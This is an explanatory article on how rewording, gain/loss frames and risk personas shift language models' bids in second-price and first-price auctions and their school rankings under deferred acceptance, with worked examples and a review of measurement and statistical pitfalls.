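# How wording, framing and personas change the way language models bid and report in economic mechanisms

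## Mechanisms and what it means to change only the words

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' bids or reports into an allocation and sometimes payments. An auction is a mechanism, and so is the procedure by which a school district assigns pupils to schools. Participants can now delegate their bidding or ranking to a large language model, a program trained on a lot of text that responds to written instructions. Researchers have begun to test these models in auctions, matching procedures and bargaining games that economists designed for human subjects. In many of these experiments, the model's choice changes when the experimenter rewords the instructions but keeps the payoffs the same. Whether that change is a mistake depends on what the best choice was, which depends on the mechanism.

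### Three mechanisms

In a second-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose Dana values a lamp at $30 and does not know what the others will bid. No other bid ever does better for her than $30, and some do worse. If the highest rival bid is $20, she gains $10 whether she bids $25, $30 or $35, because her own bid does not set the price. If the highest rival bid is $28, a bid of $30 gains her $2 and a bid of $25 gains nothing. If it is $33, a bid of $30 loses the auction and she pays nothing, while a bid of $35 wins the lamp for $33, which is $3 more than it is worth to her.

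An action is a dominant strategy if it does at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy. Brown University's lecture notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) give the general proof, which uses the same two cases. The highest rival bid is either below Dana's value or above it, and in both cases bidding her value gets her the best available result. Dana doesn't need to guess what her rivals will bid, but the proof does assume private values, meaning that she knows what the lamp is worth to her and nothing the others know would change her mind.

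A first-price auction differs only in that the winner pays their own bid. Bidding $30 now gains Dana nothing even if she wins, so she should bid less. How much less depends on the competition. Suppose she faces two rivals. Each is equally likely to value the lamp at any amount from $0 to $60, and each bids two-thirds of their value. Her prospects are then as follows.

| Dana's bid | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Expected gain |
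|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 14% | $15 | $2.11 |
| $20 | 25% | $10 | $2.50 |
| $25 | 39% | $5 | $1.95 |
| $30 | 56% | $0 | $0 |

Her best bid is $20, two-thirds of her value, so all three bidders are doing the best they can against the others, which makes this an equilibrium. Brown University's *Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in the First-Price Auction* (2020) shows more generally that with *n* bidders and evenly spread values, each bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of their value. Unlike the $30 bid in the second-price auction, the $20 bid is a good choice only if Dana's beliefs about her rivals are accurate.

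Deferred acceptance assigns people to places, such as school seats, without using payments. Applicants rank the schools and apply to the top one on their list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority there, up to its number of seats, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A school may drop someone it was holding when a higher-priority applicant applies. The procedure ends when no school has anyone left to reject.

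Suppose three schools have one seat each. Ana values a place at X at 80, at Y at 60 and at Z at 30. Ben also wants X most and has priority over her there. Cal wants Y most, then Z, but Ana has priority over Cal at Y. Under deferred acceptance, if Ana ranks truthfully, she applies to X, loses to Ben, then applies to Y and displaces Cal, who goes to Z. She ends with 60. Ranking Y first would also have given her 60, but would have lost her the seat at X if Ben had applied elsewhere. She could safely try for X first because Y's acceptance of Cal was only provisional. Under the older Boston mechanism, each acceptance is final, so Cal would have taken Y in the first round and Ana would have ended at Z with 30. There she would have done better to rank Y first. Deferred acceptance makes truthful ranking a safe choice for the side that proposes, here the pupils, but the guarantee doesn't cover the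 schools.

### The prompt is the experiment

When economists run these auctions with people, they assign each subject a value, explain the rules and pay them according to the result. A model is not paid, and it receives the rules, its value and its goal as text. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, told each simulated bidder that its top priority was a bid that "maximizes your expected profit" and asked for a short plan followed by a number. A program then read the number and determined the winner and the price. Their prompts for the first-price and second-price auctions differ in a single paragraph.

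Some changes of wording therefore ought to change the bid. If the phrase about paying the second-highest bid is replaced with one about paying one's own, Dana's bid should drop from $30 to $20, and a model that ignored the change would be playing badly. Edits that look harmless can matter too. Shah and colleagues report that the prompts in an earlier run with OpenAI's GPT-4o included a rule that bids must lie between $0 and the bidder's value, which later prompts dropped. Bidding one's value was the best choice under both versions, but the earlier one forbade overbidding, so any mistakes under it could only be underbids.

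Two wordings are payoff-equivalent if they describe the same actions, information and payoffs, up to a change of labels. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally for two-player games. Some of what experimenters describe as only a change of wording is not payoff-equivalent.

### Five changes and the best action

*Restating the rules* comes closest. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, rewrote the second-price rule so that the bidder faces a "price to win" equal to the highest competing bid. Shah and colleagues told bidders to think of a sealed bid as the point at which they would drop out of a rising-price auction. Every bid leads to the same result under either description as under the standard one, and Dana should still bid $30. Changing the units belongs here too. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM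 agents across languages* (2026) rests on the observation that multiplying every payoff by the same positive constant produces the same game, so that the predicted effect on behaviour is exactly zero. (This assumes that the numbers measure what the player wants. If they are dollars, someone wary of risk might reasonably treat a gamble over $3 and a gamble over $3,000 differently.)

A restatement still has to be accurate. In a step-by-step version of deferred acceptance, Zhu and colleagues asked pupils one school at a time whether it was their favourite, and the prompt said that a school they declined "remains available". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that another pupil could take it before the next question. Truthful answers were still best, but the prompt overstated what the procedure guaranteed. Other restatements add a hint, for instance that the bid determines whether the bidder wins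 but not what they pay. The hint doesn't change the best bid, but it gives the bidder part of the proof that this bid is best.

*Redescribing outcomes as gains or losses* changes the frame. Zhu and colleagues wrote one version in which the bidder can only gain from zero, and another in which it starts with a sum equal to the highest possible value and is told what it might lose. For Dana, the second version adds $60 to every possible result. The dominance argument requires only that she prefer more money to less, so $30 remains her best bid in the second-price auction. In a first-price auction, an endowment that the experimenter really hands over might give the bidder some legitimate reason to change her bid, because it makes her richer and richer people may be more willing to take risks, but a purely verbal endowment gives no such reason.

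A subtler worry is that when a frame lists the gain and the payment separately and asks the bidder to weigh them, the bidder may give the payment more weight. Someone who felt each dollar paid as heavily as $1.50 gained would stop wanting a lamp worth $30 to them once its price reached $20. That preference is coherent, but it differs from maximising earnings, and a model with that goal makes an error if it bids $20.

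Whether *assigning a persona* should change a model's behavior depends on the mechanism. Zhu and colleagues defined risk attitudes using a coin toss that pays $0 or $10. The risk-averse persona would pay only $4 for it, the risk-neutral one $5 and the risk-seeking one $6. In a second-price auction with private values, these attitudes should not matter. Whatever her rivals bid, Dana does at least as well bidding $30 as bidding any other amount, so being cautious gives her no reason to change her bid. Zhu and colleagues say that truthful bidding stays dominant for any bidder who prefers more money to less. The same is true of deferred acceptance, where caution is no reason to move a safer school up the list.

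In a first-price auction a lower bid is a gamble, because it is less likely to win but gains more if it does. A cautious bidder should therefore bid more. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) call this a foundational result of the auction literature for symmetric bidders with private values. Suppose Dana values a gain of *x* dollars at *x* to the power *a*. Paying $4 for the coin toss implies an *a* of about 0.76, and paying $6 implies about 1.36. Maximising (30 − *b*)^*a* × *b*² over her bid *b* gives *b* = 60/(2 + *a*). She would then bid roughly $21.80 as the risk-averse character and $17.90 as the risk-seeking one, compared with $20 if she were risk-neutral.

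Human bidders broadly fit the theory. *A pure variation of risk in private-value auctions* found that reducing bidders' risk lowered their first-price bids towards the risk-neutral prediction and left their second-price bids largely unchanged. A firm can also have good reason to assign its agent a risk attitude. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025) analysed firms that compete repeatedly and choose how aggressively their agents bid, and found that in the first-price auction it is an equilibrium for both firms to pick a risk-seeking agent. This is probably because, as in the arithmetic above, risk-seeking agents bid less, so the winner keeps more.

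All of this assumes that the bidder knows what the item is worth. If the lamp may turn out to be broken, a cautious person should bid less for it in either auction. Some personas also change the bidder's goal, not just its attitude to risk, for example by making it want to win at any price or see a rival lose. A benchmark based on earnings doesn't apply to these personas without further argument.

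*Adding an irrelevant number* creates an anchor if the number pulls the answer towards it. Whether a number is irrelevant can depend on the auction. A random figure, such as the last digits of an account number, is irrelevant in any auction. But suppose Dana reads that a similar lamp sold for $45 last week. With private values and a second-price rule, she should ignore this, even though she may learn a lot about her rivals from it, because her best bid doesn't depend on them. Under a first-price rule, the same sentence is evidence about the bids she has to beat. If she is unsure what the lamp is worth, it may be evidence about that too.

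In their school choice prompts, Zhu and colleagues tell every pupil which schools most applicants seem to favour. This would help a pupil choose a ranking under the Boston mechanism, but under deferred acceptance the best ranking is the pupil's own order of preference, which is printed in the same prompt.

*Adding a message from an interested party* is the least clear-cut of the five. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) studies models that recommend one of two products with matched prices, ratings and specifications, where one product carries an extra sentence from the seller. The paper separates sentences that may inform the shopper, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers chose the product, from rewordings that preserve the facts, such as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". A shift in recommendations between the last two can only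 come from presentation. A shift after the popularity claim can reflect both information and presentation, and the paper notes that this kind of influence does not by itself show an irrational bias.

How much a best-seller claim should change a shopper's valuation of a product depends on which sellers can make it. Suppose a pair of headphones is equally likely to be good, and worth $120, or bad, and worth $80, so its average value is $100. If 80% of good products and 40% of bad ones carry the best-seller line, a shopper who sees it should put the chance that the headphones are good at two-thirds and value them at about $107. If every seller can print the line whatever the product's quality, and does, it gives the shopper no information and the value stays at $100. Unless an experiment specifies which case applies, there is no exact right answer to compare the model's answer with.

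From here on, a shift counts as an error only if the best action is the same before and after the change. If there is also a single best action, two different bids cannot both be right, but the shift alone does not show which one is wrong, and the rewording may have moved the model towards the best bid. If the best action changes, the bid should move in the right direction and by a sensible amount. A bid that never moves proves little because, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out, a model can be perfectly stable by ignoring the game. How much a wrong bid costs is a separate question, since Dana's $25 costs her nothing when the best rival offers $20.

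### Who has a stake in the answer

People who delegate purchases or bids have the most direct interest in how wording affects agents. Buecheler and colleagues compare a seller's sentence to a hidden discount, because it makes the agent more likely to pick the product without changing the price, and the buyer never sees it. A buyer who receives only the recommendation has no chance to notice the sales pitch and has to trust that the agent allowed for it. Users can also do damage themselves by writing a clumsy persona for the agent.

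Mechanism designers care about wording for a different reason. A strategy-proof rule protects only participants who recognise that reporting truthfully is safe, and people often do not. In a second-price experiment by Kagel and Levin, which Shah and colleagues use as a benchmark, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's value and only 27% were equal to it. If the bidders are models, designers can design and test the description of the rule along with the rule itself, as Zhu and colleagues do.

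Some researchers use models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. Shah and colleagues tested how well this works with three large models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The models broadly reproduced the human ranking of which auction formats are harder to play well, but their errors differed from human errors in size and often in direction. In the second-price auction, about 92% of the human bids that departed from value were too high, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's errant bids were too low. The simulated bidders were given only a value and a profit goal, with no personality. A researcher who adds personas to make the simulated subjects more lifelike has to work out whether a change in the bids reflects the kind of person described or just the wording of the description.

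## How sensitivity to wording is measured

To test whether wording matters, an experimenter writes two prompts that describe the same game, gives each to the model many times and compares the answers. It is easy to mistake random variation in the answers, or an unintended difference in the game described, for an effect of wording.

### When two prompts describe the same game

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues begin with a game in which two players each choose from a list of actions, and every combination of actions has a payoff for each player. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both cooperate get 5 each and two who both defect get 3 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and leaves the other with 2. A new wording is payoff-equivalent if its actions pair off one-to-one with the original actions and every combination still pays what it paid before. In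 symbols:

*u*ᵢ′(ℓ₁(*a*₁), ℓ₂(*a*₂)) = *u*ᵢ(*a*₁, *a*₂)

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two players' actions, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the rules that rename them, *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff in the original game, and *u*ᵢ′ is the payoff under the new wording.

A story about two shops that can "hold the price" or "undercut" passes the test if it assigns the payoffs 5, 3, 10 and 2 to the right outcomes. It fails if it adds that the shops will deal with each other again next month, because undercutting then has consequences that the payoffs leave out. A story can also change what a player expects the other to do, which the definition doesn't cover. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this doesn't change the best action, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

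In auctions, bidders have private values, so both prompts must also give each bidder the same information. An ascending clock is more than a rewording because it changes the available actions, replacing a single bid with a series of decisions to stay or leave.

The equivalence of two wordings is easiest to check when the change is arithmetical. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* changed only the units, and the five commercial models it covers still changed how often they cooperated. Ordinary paraphrases are harder to check. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether language models that grade other models' output change their verdicts when the grading instruction is reworded. They had to withdraw an earlier version of their benchmark, in part because one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which made consistent models look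 inconsistent. A program now checks, among other things, that paired instructions require the same set of answers in the same direction, but they concede that this doesn't prove the instructions require the same judgement.

### From repeated answers to a distance

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one answer per wording is weak evidence of how the model responds to that wording. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues therefore define a model's behaviour under a wording as a probability distribution over actions, which they estimate by repeating the query and recording how often the model picks each action. If a model cooperates in 70% of its answers under one wording and 40% under another, the two distributions differ by 0.30. This difference in cooperation rates is the easiest measure to read when there are only two actions.

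Their main score is less direct. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two:

*D* = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), where *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2

KL(*p* ‖ *m*) is the sum, over all actions, of *p* × log(*p*/*m*). Dividing *D* by log 2 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a robustness score. Identical behaviour scores 1, and a complete reversal, from never cooperating to always cooperating, scores 0. If there are more than two wordings, the game's score comes from the pair that produces the most different behaviour.

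For the model that moves from 70% to 40%, *D* is about 0.046 and the score is 0.93. This score suggests near-perfect stability, even though the model changes its choice in almost a third of cases. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so moderate shifts lower the score only slightly. It is therefore useful to read a robustness score alongside the plain difference in rates.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report both, using data from a 2024 experiment by Lorè and Heydari instead of running models themselves. In that experiment, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played four games under several stories, with 300 trials for each combination. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the cooperation rates off the published charts for two of the stories, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4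 never cooperated under the business story but cooperated in 98.7% of trials under the friendly one.

They then shrank every effect by 30%, which is the main reason they call the benchmark conservative. After the shrinkage, the average robustness score is 0.783 and the friendly story raises cooperation by 0.307. Without it, the figures are about 0.69 and 0.44. They chose the 30% as a stress test and say it does not estimate the error in reading the charts. The shrinkage is useful for a reader who doubts that framing matters at all, because the effect survives it. It is less suitable for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a negotiation, because it makes the models look steadier than they are in the data. Leaving out the other three stories can also make the models look steadier, because the score is based on the worst pair of wordings and adding more can only lower it. Their confidence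 intervals, about one percentage point either side, cover only the randomness of 300 trials per combination.

GPT-3.5 was the most stable of the three models by this score, at 0.967 after shrinkage. This doesn't indicate skill, because the score can be high even when a model makes consistent mistakes. In Prisoner's Delight, one of the four games, cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. GPT-4 always cooperated under both stories. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 19% of trials under the business story and 43% under the friendly one, so most of its choices were mistakes under both.

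### The noise floor

The model in the earlier example cooperates 70% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. If the experimenter sends the first wording again, the model might cooperate in 60% of its answers. The two sets of answers to the same prompt would then differ by 0.10, and any effect of wording has to be clearly larger than that noise floor.

Whether the 0.30 gap stands out depends on how many answers each percentage is based on. With 20 answers in each set, identical prompts will differ by about 0.12 on average, so the gap of 0.10 between them is ordinary. If the wording had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 14 out of 20 and 8 out of 20 would still arise about one time in nine. With 200 answers in each set, the 0.30 gap is more than six standard errors wide, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But identical prompts would then differ by 0.10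 or more only about 3% of the time, which suggests that something else changed between the two sets, for instance that the provider updated the model.

Pooling the two baseline sets gives 65%, and the best estimate of the effect is then 0.25. Subtracting 0.10 from 0.30 would give 0.20, but this is crude because the first set may have been too high or the second too low. A related problem affects any distance that cannot be negative, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Noise can only push it up from zero, so two finite sets of answers will nearly always show some distance even when the wording has no effect.

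*Compared to What?* (2026), which tests medical triage prompts, uses a permutation test to check whether the gap between two wordings exceeds the noise. The test pools the answers from both wordings, shuffles the labels saying which answer came from which wording, and recalculates the gap. The *p*-value is the share of 10,000 shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. A small *p*-value shows only that the gap exceeds the noise, and with enough queries even a one-point shift will produce one. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) therefore calculates the size of the shift separately from its significance. Its method also works on free text, which it converts into numerical representations and compares by distance, so it could be used on a bargaining agent's messages as well as its prices.

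Even when a change in bids exceeds sampling noise, its cause can be unclear. If an experimenter adds a cautious persona and the bids change, the cause may be the caution or simply the fact that the prompt is different. *Compared to What?* treats repeated sampling as the weaker reference and also tests whether the targeted change moves the answers more than a harmless rewording of the same magnitude. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) observes that conventional tests often find a significant change after an edit that doesn't affect the meaning. For questions with two possible answers, it samples several wordings that count as equivalent to the original and tests whether the new prompt's answer rate is close to theirs. If harmless rewordings of the 70% prompt produce rates anywhere from 45% to 80%, a persona that produces 40% is very weak evidence of an effect. If they all fall between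 65% and 75%, the persona probably had an effect.

Noise in a model's answers can also hide its sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues put each item to a model four times, twice with wording A and twice with wording B. They measure how often the verdict stays the same when the wording changes, and subtract how often it stays the same when the wording is repeated. A model that answers yes or no by tossing a coin agrees with itself half the time in both cases, so the difference is zero and the model appears insensitive. They therefore don't interpret any result where the model agrees with itself on repeats less than 90% of the time. When they ran a judge inside an agent harness, the software that lets a model act in several steps, it looked less sensitive to wording than it did through a direct connection, because its agreement on repeats had fallen more than its agreement across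 wordings.

### Measuring a shifted bid

Bids are numbers, so it matters how far they move as well as how often. The simplest measure is the bid deviation, which is the bid minus the benchmark bid. In a second-price auction, the benchmark is the bidder's value. Suppose Dana bids $25 for a lamp worth $30 to her, and another bidder offers $45 for one worth $40. Their signed deviations are −$5 and +$5, which average to zero, while their absolute deviations average $5. The signed average shows whether bids tend to be too low or too high, but it can be zero even when no bid matches its benchmark.

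Zhu and colleagues tested a prompt that sets out the winning and losing cases of a second-price auction. Claude 3.5 Haiku already bid only $0.49 below value on average, and the prompt did not improve this signed average. But it cut Claude's absolute error from $2.02 to $1.11. Claude's overbids and underbids had been cancelling out in the signed average, and the prompt brought both closer to value.

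Comparing auction formats requires a common scale, since a $2 error means more where bids are small. Shah and colleagues use the scaled mean absolute deviation:

SMAD = 100 × (average of |*b* − *b*\*|) / (average of *b*\*)

where *b* is a bid and *b*\* is the benchmark for that bidder. For Dana and the other bidder, the average error is $5 and the average benchmark is $35, so the SMAD is 14.3%. Part of any difference between formats comes from the denominator. If three bidders have values averaging $30, the benchmark averages $30 in a second-price auction and $20 in a first-price one, so the same $2 error counts as 6.7% in the first case and 10% in the second. The best first-price bid also depends on the rivals and on attitudes to risk, so a large SMAD in that format is a distance from theory and isn't necessarily a mistake.

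Comparing the signed and scaled measures shows how much of the error came from overbids and how much from underbids. Shah and colleagues report that GPT-4o, given the standard description of a second-price auction, had a SMAD of 11.8% and an average signed deviation of −11.8% on the same scale, so practically every error was an underbid. Claude's SMAD was 8.1% and its signed average was +2.2%, which means that overbids made up about 5.2 points of the error and underbids about 2.9. When the prompt described the sealed bid as a drop-out point in a rising-price auction, Claude's SMAD fell slightly to 7.1% and its signed average became −4.2%, with overbids contributing about 1.5 points and underbids 5.6.

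Shah and colleagues also measure the share of bids that fall within 2% of the benchmark. For Claude, the new description cut that share from 28% to 7%, while making the average error slightly smaller and reversing its direction. Whether this is an improvement depends on which measure the experimenter cares about, and reporting only the size of the average error would make it look like one.

### Measuring a changed ranking

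In matching, the model submits a ranked list of schools. Zhu and colleagues compare it with the true preferences using the normalised Kendall distance, the share of pairs of schools that the list puts in the wrong order. Four schools make six pairs, so swapping the first and second choices gets one pair wrong, a distance of 17%, and moving the favourite to the bottom gets three wrong, a distance of 50%. With the standard description, Zhu and colleagues found an average distance of 4.2%, or about one reversed pair for every four rankings.

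The distance counts every swap equally. In the earlier example, Ana would have lost nothing by reversing X and Y, but a swap that looks identical could make another pupil lose a seat.

The distance measure also fails when the procedure doesn't collect a full list. In the step-by-step version of deferred acceptance, a pupil who accepts the first school offered has ranked no pairs, and the software of Zhu and colleagues recorded a distance of zero. All four models scored zero. When Zhu and colleagues instead checked each answer against the pupil's preferences, Claude had made 16 errors in 194 decisions (8.2%). This can't be compared with the 4.2% for complete rankings, because one is a share of decisions and the other a share of pairs.

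### Samples that are smaller than they look

Language models are cheap to query, so experiments often report thousands of observations, many of which add almost no information. Zhu and colleagues asked every bidder for a short written plan before its bid, and collected 14,073 plans from sealed second-price auctions. Roughly 40% were byte-identical to another plan from the same model, in the same condition and with the same value, and came with the same bid. Removing the copies left 8,839. The models ran at a temperature of 0.5, which allows only moderate randomness, and were close to deterministic once they had been told their value. If Dana's prompt goes out 50 times and returns $29.90 every time, the experimenter learns how the model bids at a value of $30 but not at other values. Standard errors that treat these as 50 independent observations are far too small. The main findings of Zhu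 and colleagues held up without the duplicates, but the effective sample size is nearer to the number of distinct values than to the number of rows.

Bids from the same run also share whatever was peculiar to that run. Zhu and colleagues had one run for each model in each condition, so a difference between two conditions might partly reflect a difference between two runs. They calculate their main *p*-values by treating runs, not bids, as the independent units, and some of their comparisons rest on only 8 to 12 runs. In a stricter check that treats the four models as the units, neither of their two main improvements in bidding is significant, even though all four models improved in both cases. If this test works by flipping the sign of each model's effect, it could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, because four models give only 16 patterns and the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value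 is 0.125.

Models from the same company share training data and methods, so they are not fully independent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their 25 judges by the company that trained them, two of their four claims no longer held.

Testing many wordings at once also raises the chance of a false positive. Zhu and colleagues tried 20 interventions. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one came out significant at the 5% level. Their two main improvements had *p*-values of 0.015 and 0.017, the fourth and fifth smallest of the 20. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries, multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests divided by its rank, counting from the smallest. This gives 0.068 for the fifth (0.017 × 20/5) and 0.075 for the fourth, which is then lowered to 0.068 because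 a smaller *p*-value may not end up with a larger corrected one. Neither passes the usual 5% threshold. Zhu and colleagues had designated the two as primary comparisons, to be judged without correction, and they report both versions. The corrected figure is safer for a reader who picks the best prompt from all 20.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that a wording is harmless. One prompt told the bidder to think about the worst case for each bid, and the average error fell from $3.24 to $3.07 (*p* = 0.81). Zhu and colleagues used a separate equivalence test to establish that the change was smaller than $1 in either direction, which is a wide margin for an error of about $3. The average also doesn't show that two models improved and two got worse.

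### Reading the answers

Before researchers can calculate sensitivity, a program has to extract a decision from the model's text, and extraction errors can look like sensitivity to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and concluded that much of the sensitivity in published results came from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly. Sensitivity fell substantially when another model scored the answers. Such errors are less likely when the model puts its bid inside a labelled tag, because the program doesn't have to interpret the surrounding text. They are a greater concern when the program has to find a choice or a price in free conversation.

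Missing answers can mislead as much as misread ones. In Shah and colleagues' ascending auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy but never completed the price-by-price procedure, so it left no bids to analyse even though it could apparently identify the right strategy. Zhu and colleagues found that their own records listed bidders in the order they left the auction. An earlier analysis had matched them by position, which overstated the errors of newer models roughly tenfold.

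The model's explanations are unreliable as extra evidence because a prompt tends to supply the vocabulary that researchers then look for. When Zhu and colleagues gave bidders a risk-averse persona, the share of plans using the language of risk rose from 29% to 99%. When they replaced "second-highest bid" in the rules with "price to win", the share mentioning the second price fell from 33% to zero, because the phrase was no longer in the prompt. Another prompt improved the bids by explaining that the bid decides whether a bidder wins but not what it pays, yet none of the 600 plans written under it repeated the point.

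When a plan included a dollar amount, the bid nearly always matched it, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The plans therefore predict the model's bid well, but they are a poor guide to whether it understood the rule.

### A design that could settle the question

If a model bids differently in a second-price auction when given a cautious prompt instead of a neutral one, the difference could come from the caution or the phrasing. One way to measure the effect of phrasing is to vary it while keeping the persona the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) writes the same strategic persona as a paragraph, a bulleted profile and a two-column table, and differences among the three layouts show how much the model reacts to form alone. In a separate comparison, it keeps the persona fixed and describes the same payoffs in standard, moral or risk-laden terms.

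If the prompt versions are the independent units, three per condition are too few for a firm answer. Six prompts can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a permutation test can't produce a two-sided *p*-value below 0.10. Five versions per condition allow 252 divisions and a minimum of 0.008. Testing all ten prompts on the same 40 values, drawn in advance, takes 400 queries per model and prevents luck in the draw from favouring either condition. Sending the five neutral prompts again on another day adds 200 queries and measures the noise floor.

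The second-price auction suits this test because the best bid is known, so the experimenter can tell which persona bids worse as well as whether the two differ. The experimenter should also record the rivals' bids, which are needed to calculate how much a bidder lost by deviating $5 from the best bid.

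## Gain and loss frames, risk attitudes and assigned characters

An experimenter can change the prompt without changing the rules of the auction, either by describing the same money differently or by giving the model a character to play. Neither kind of change gives the model any information about how the auction works.

### Five descriptions of the same money

People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. If language models have picked up this tendency from human writing, their bids could depend on whether the prompt describes an outcome as a gain or a loss. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, in second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. None of their five frames changes the best bid, which is always the bidder's value.

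| Frame | Description in the prompt | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | The standard rules | $3.13 |
| Gain | Every outcome is a gain from zero | $3.06 |
| Loss | The bidder starts with the highest possible value and thinks about what it might lose | $3.73 |
| Mixed | Every outcome has a gain and a loss to weigh against each other | $3.68 |
| Endowment | The bidder starts with a sum of money, and any payment comes out of it | $4.00 |
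| Willingness to accept or pay | The bidder compares the price at which it would sell with the price at which it would buy | $2.46 |

On a signed average, the four models bid $2.67 below value under the standard rules. The gap grew to $3.44 under the loss frame and $3.40 under the endowment frame, but shrank to $2.51 under the gain frame and $2.17 when the models compared buying and selling prices. Zhu and colleagues conclude that these framings do not improve play and often worsen it.

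The claim that they worsen it has weak support. None of the five frames has a detectable effect on the absolute error after correction for the 20 prompts in the study. The endowment frame has the lowest corrected *p*-value, at 0.10, and the loss frame's is 0.93. The frame about buying and selling prices reduced the error by $0.67, slightly more than the loss frame increased it. If the harm from the loss frame were taken as established, the same evidence would also show that comparing buying and selling prices helps.

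The frames may still increase errors. Three sets of baseline runs with nearly identical prompts had average errors of $3.13, $3.16 and $3.24, so the $0.87 rise under the endowment frame is much larger than the variation between baselines. But each model had only one run under each frame, and the models differ a lot from one another. More runs could confirm the effect or make it disappear.

It is also unclear whether loss aversion should raise or lower a bid. Zhu and colleagues note that bids were lower under the loss frame, the opposite of what a naive application of the theory would predict. Dana should bid more if she thinks of missing the lamp as a loss, but less if she thinks of the payment as a loss, like the bidder in the earlier example who stopped wanting a $30 lamp once its price reached $20. Loss aversion could therefore be used to explain a change in either direction after the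 fact.

In school choice, the errors were larger. Most frames raised the share of misordered pairs above the 4.2% found with the standard description. The frame about buying and selling prices, which did best in the auctions, did worst here, at about 12.6%. That average covers only the models with data, so it may not be directly comparable with the baseline. For Claude and Gemini alone, for example, the baseline would be 6.7%. The price frame may have done badly because pupils pay nothing and have no seat to sell, so comparing prices has no obvious meaning for them.

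### Cautious and daring bidders

The cautious, neutral and daring personas of Zhu and colleagues would pay $4, $5 and $6 for the coin toss, but each should bid its value in these auctions.

The cautious persona nevertheless raised the average absolute error from $3.20 to $4.71, and the error rose in all four models. The corrected *p*-value is 0.027. The effect did not pass a stricter test that treats each model as a single observation, but four models are probably too few for any effect to pass it. The average signed error was −$4.71, the same size as the absolute error, so practically every error was now an underbid.

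A model could arrive at nearly the same figure by mistakenly discounting the item as if it were a gamble. Someone who pays $4 for a coin toss worth $5 on average takes 20% off, and 20% of the average value in these auctions ($24.50) is $4.90. That discount makes sense for the coin toss, where the payoff is uncertain, but not for the item, because the bidder knows exactly what it is worth. The match may be a coincidence, because the models were already underbidding without a persona.

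The daring persona had a very different effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which bid $8.40 above value on average, far more than a 20% mark-up would explain. Zhu and colleagues describe the other models as less affected, and the average absolute error across all four models rose only from $3.20 to $3.49.

These figures only fit together if the other three models improved. If the four models count equally, Claude's error alone adds at least $2.10 to the average, so the other three have an average error of no more than about $1.85. Under the standard rules, Gemini had underbid by $1.63 on average, GPT-4o by $3.28 and Gemma by $5.27, an average of about $3.40. The persona seems to have raised bids that were too low, which happened to bring them closer to value. It would be a mistake to recommend the daring persona on this basis, because it corrected one error by adding another in the opposite direction,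 and for Claude the second error was much larger.

In matching, the cautious persona raised the share of misordered pairs from 4.2% to about 18.8%, or more than one reversed pair per ranking. The models may have moved schools where they had high priority up the list, as a cautious pupil might under the Boston mechanism. This is a guess, because Zhu and colleagues logged the models' explanations in matching but did not score them.

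The neutral persona also made the rankings worse, though less so. It only tells the model to do what a pupil without a persona would already do, so some of the harm probably comes from putting a gambling example in a prompt about schools, whatever attitude the example expresses. The neutral persona slightly improved the auction bids, with an average error of $2.57, but this change was not statistically significant.

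### Bias or obedience

A user who asked for a cautious agent and got one that bids low might reasonably say that it did what they asked. Nearly every plan written under the cautious persona used the language of risk, so the models clearly responded to the instruction. On this view, the fault lies with whoever wrote an instruction that is irrelevant in the auction.

The instruction describes a preference between gambles. A person with exactly that preference would still bid their value, because a lower bid would not protect them from anything. A model that followed the instruction precisely would therefore not change its bid.

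Confusion with a first-price auction does not explain the result, although many of the models' plans did follow first-price logic, such as bidding just below value to keep a profit margin. Under that logic, the cautious models should have raised their bids and the daring ones should have lowered them, as the risk-seeking bidder does in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), but the models did the opposite.

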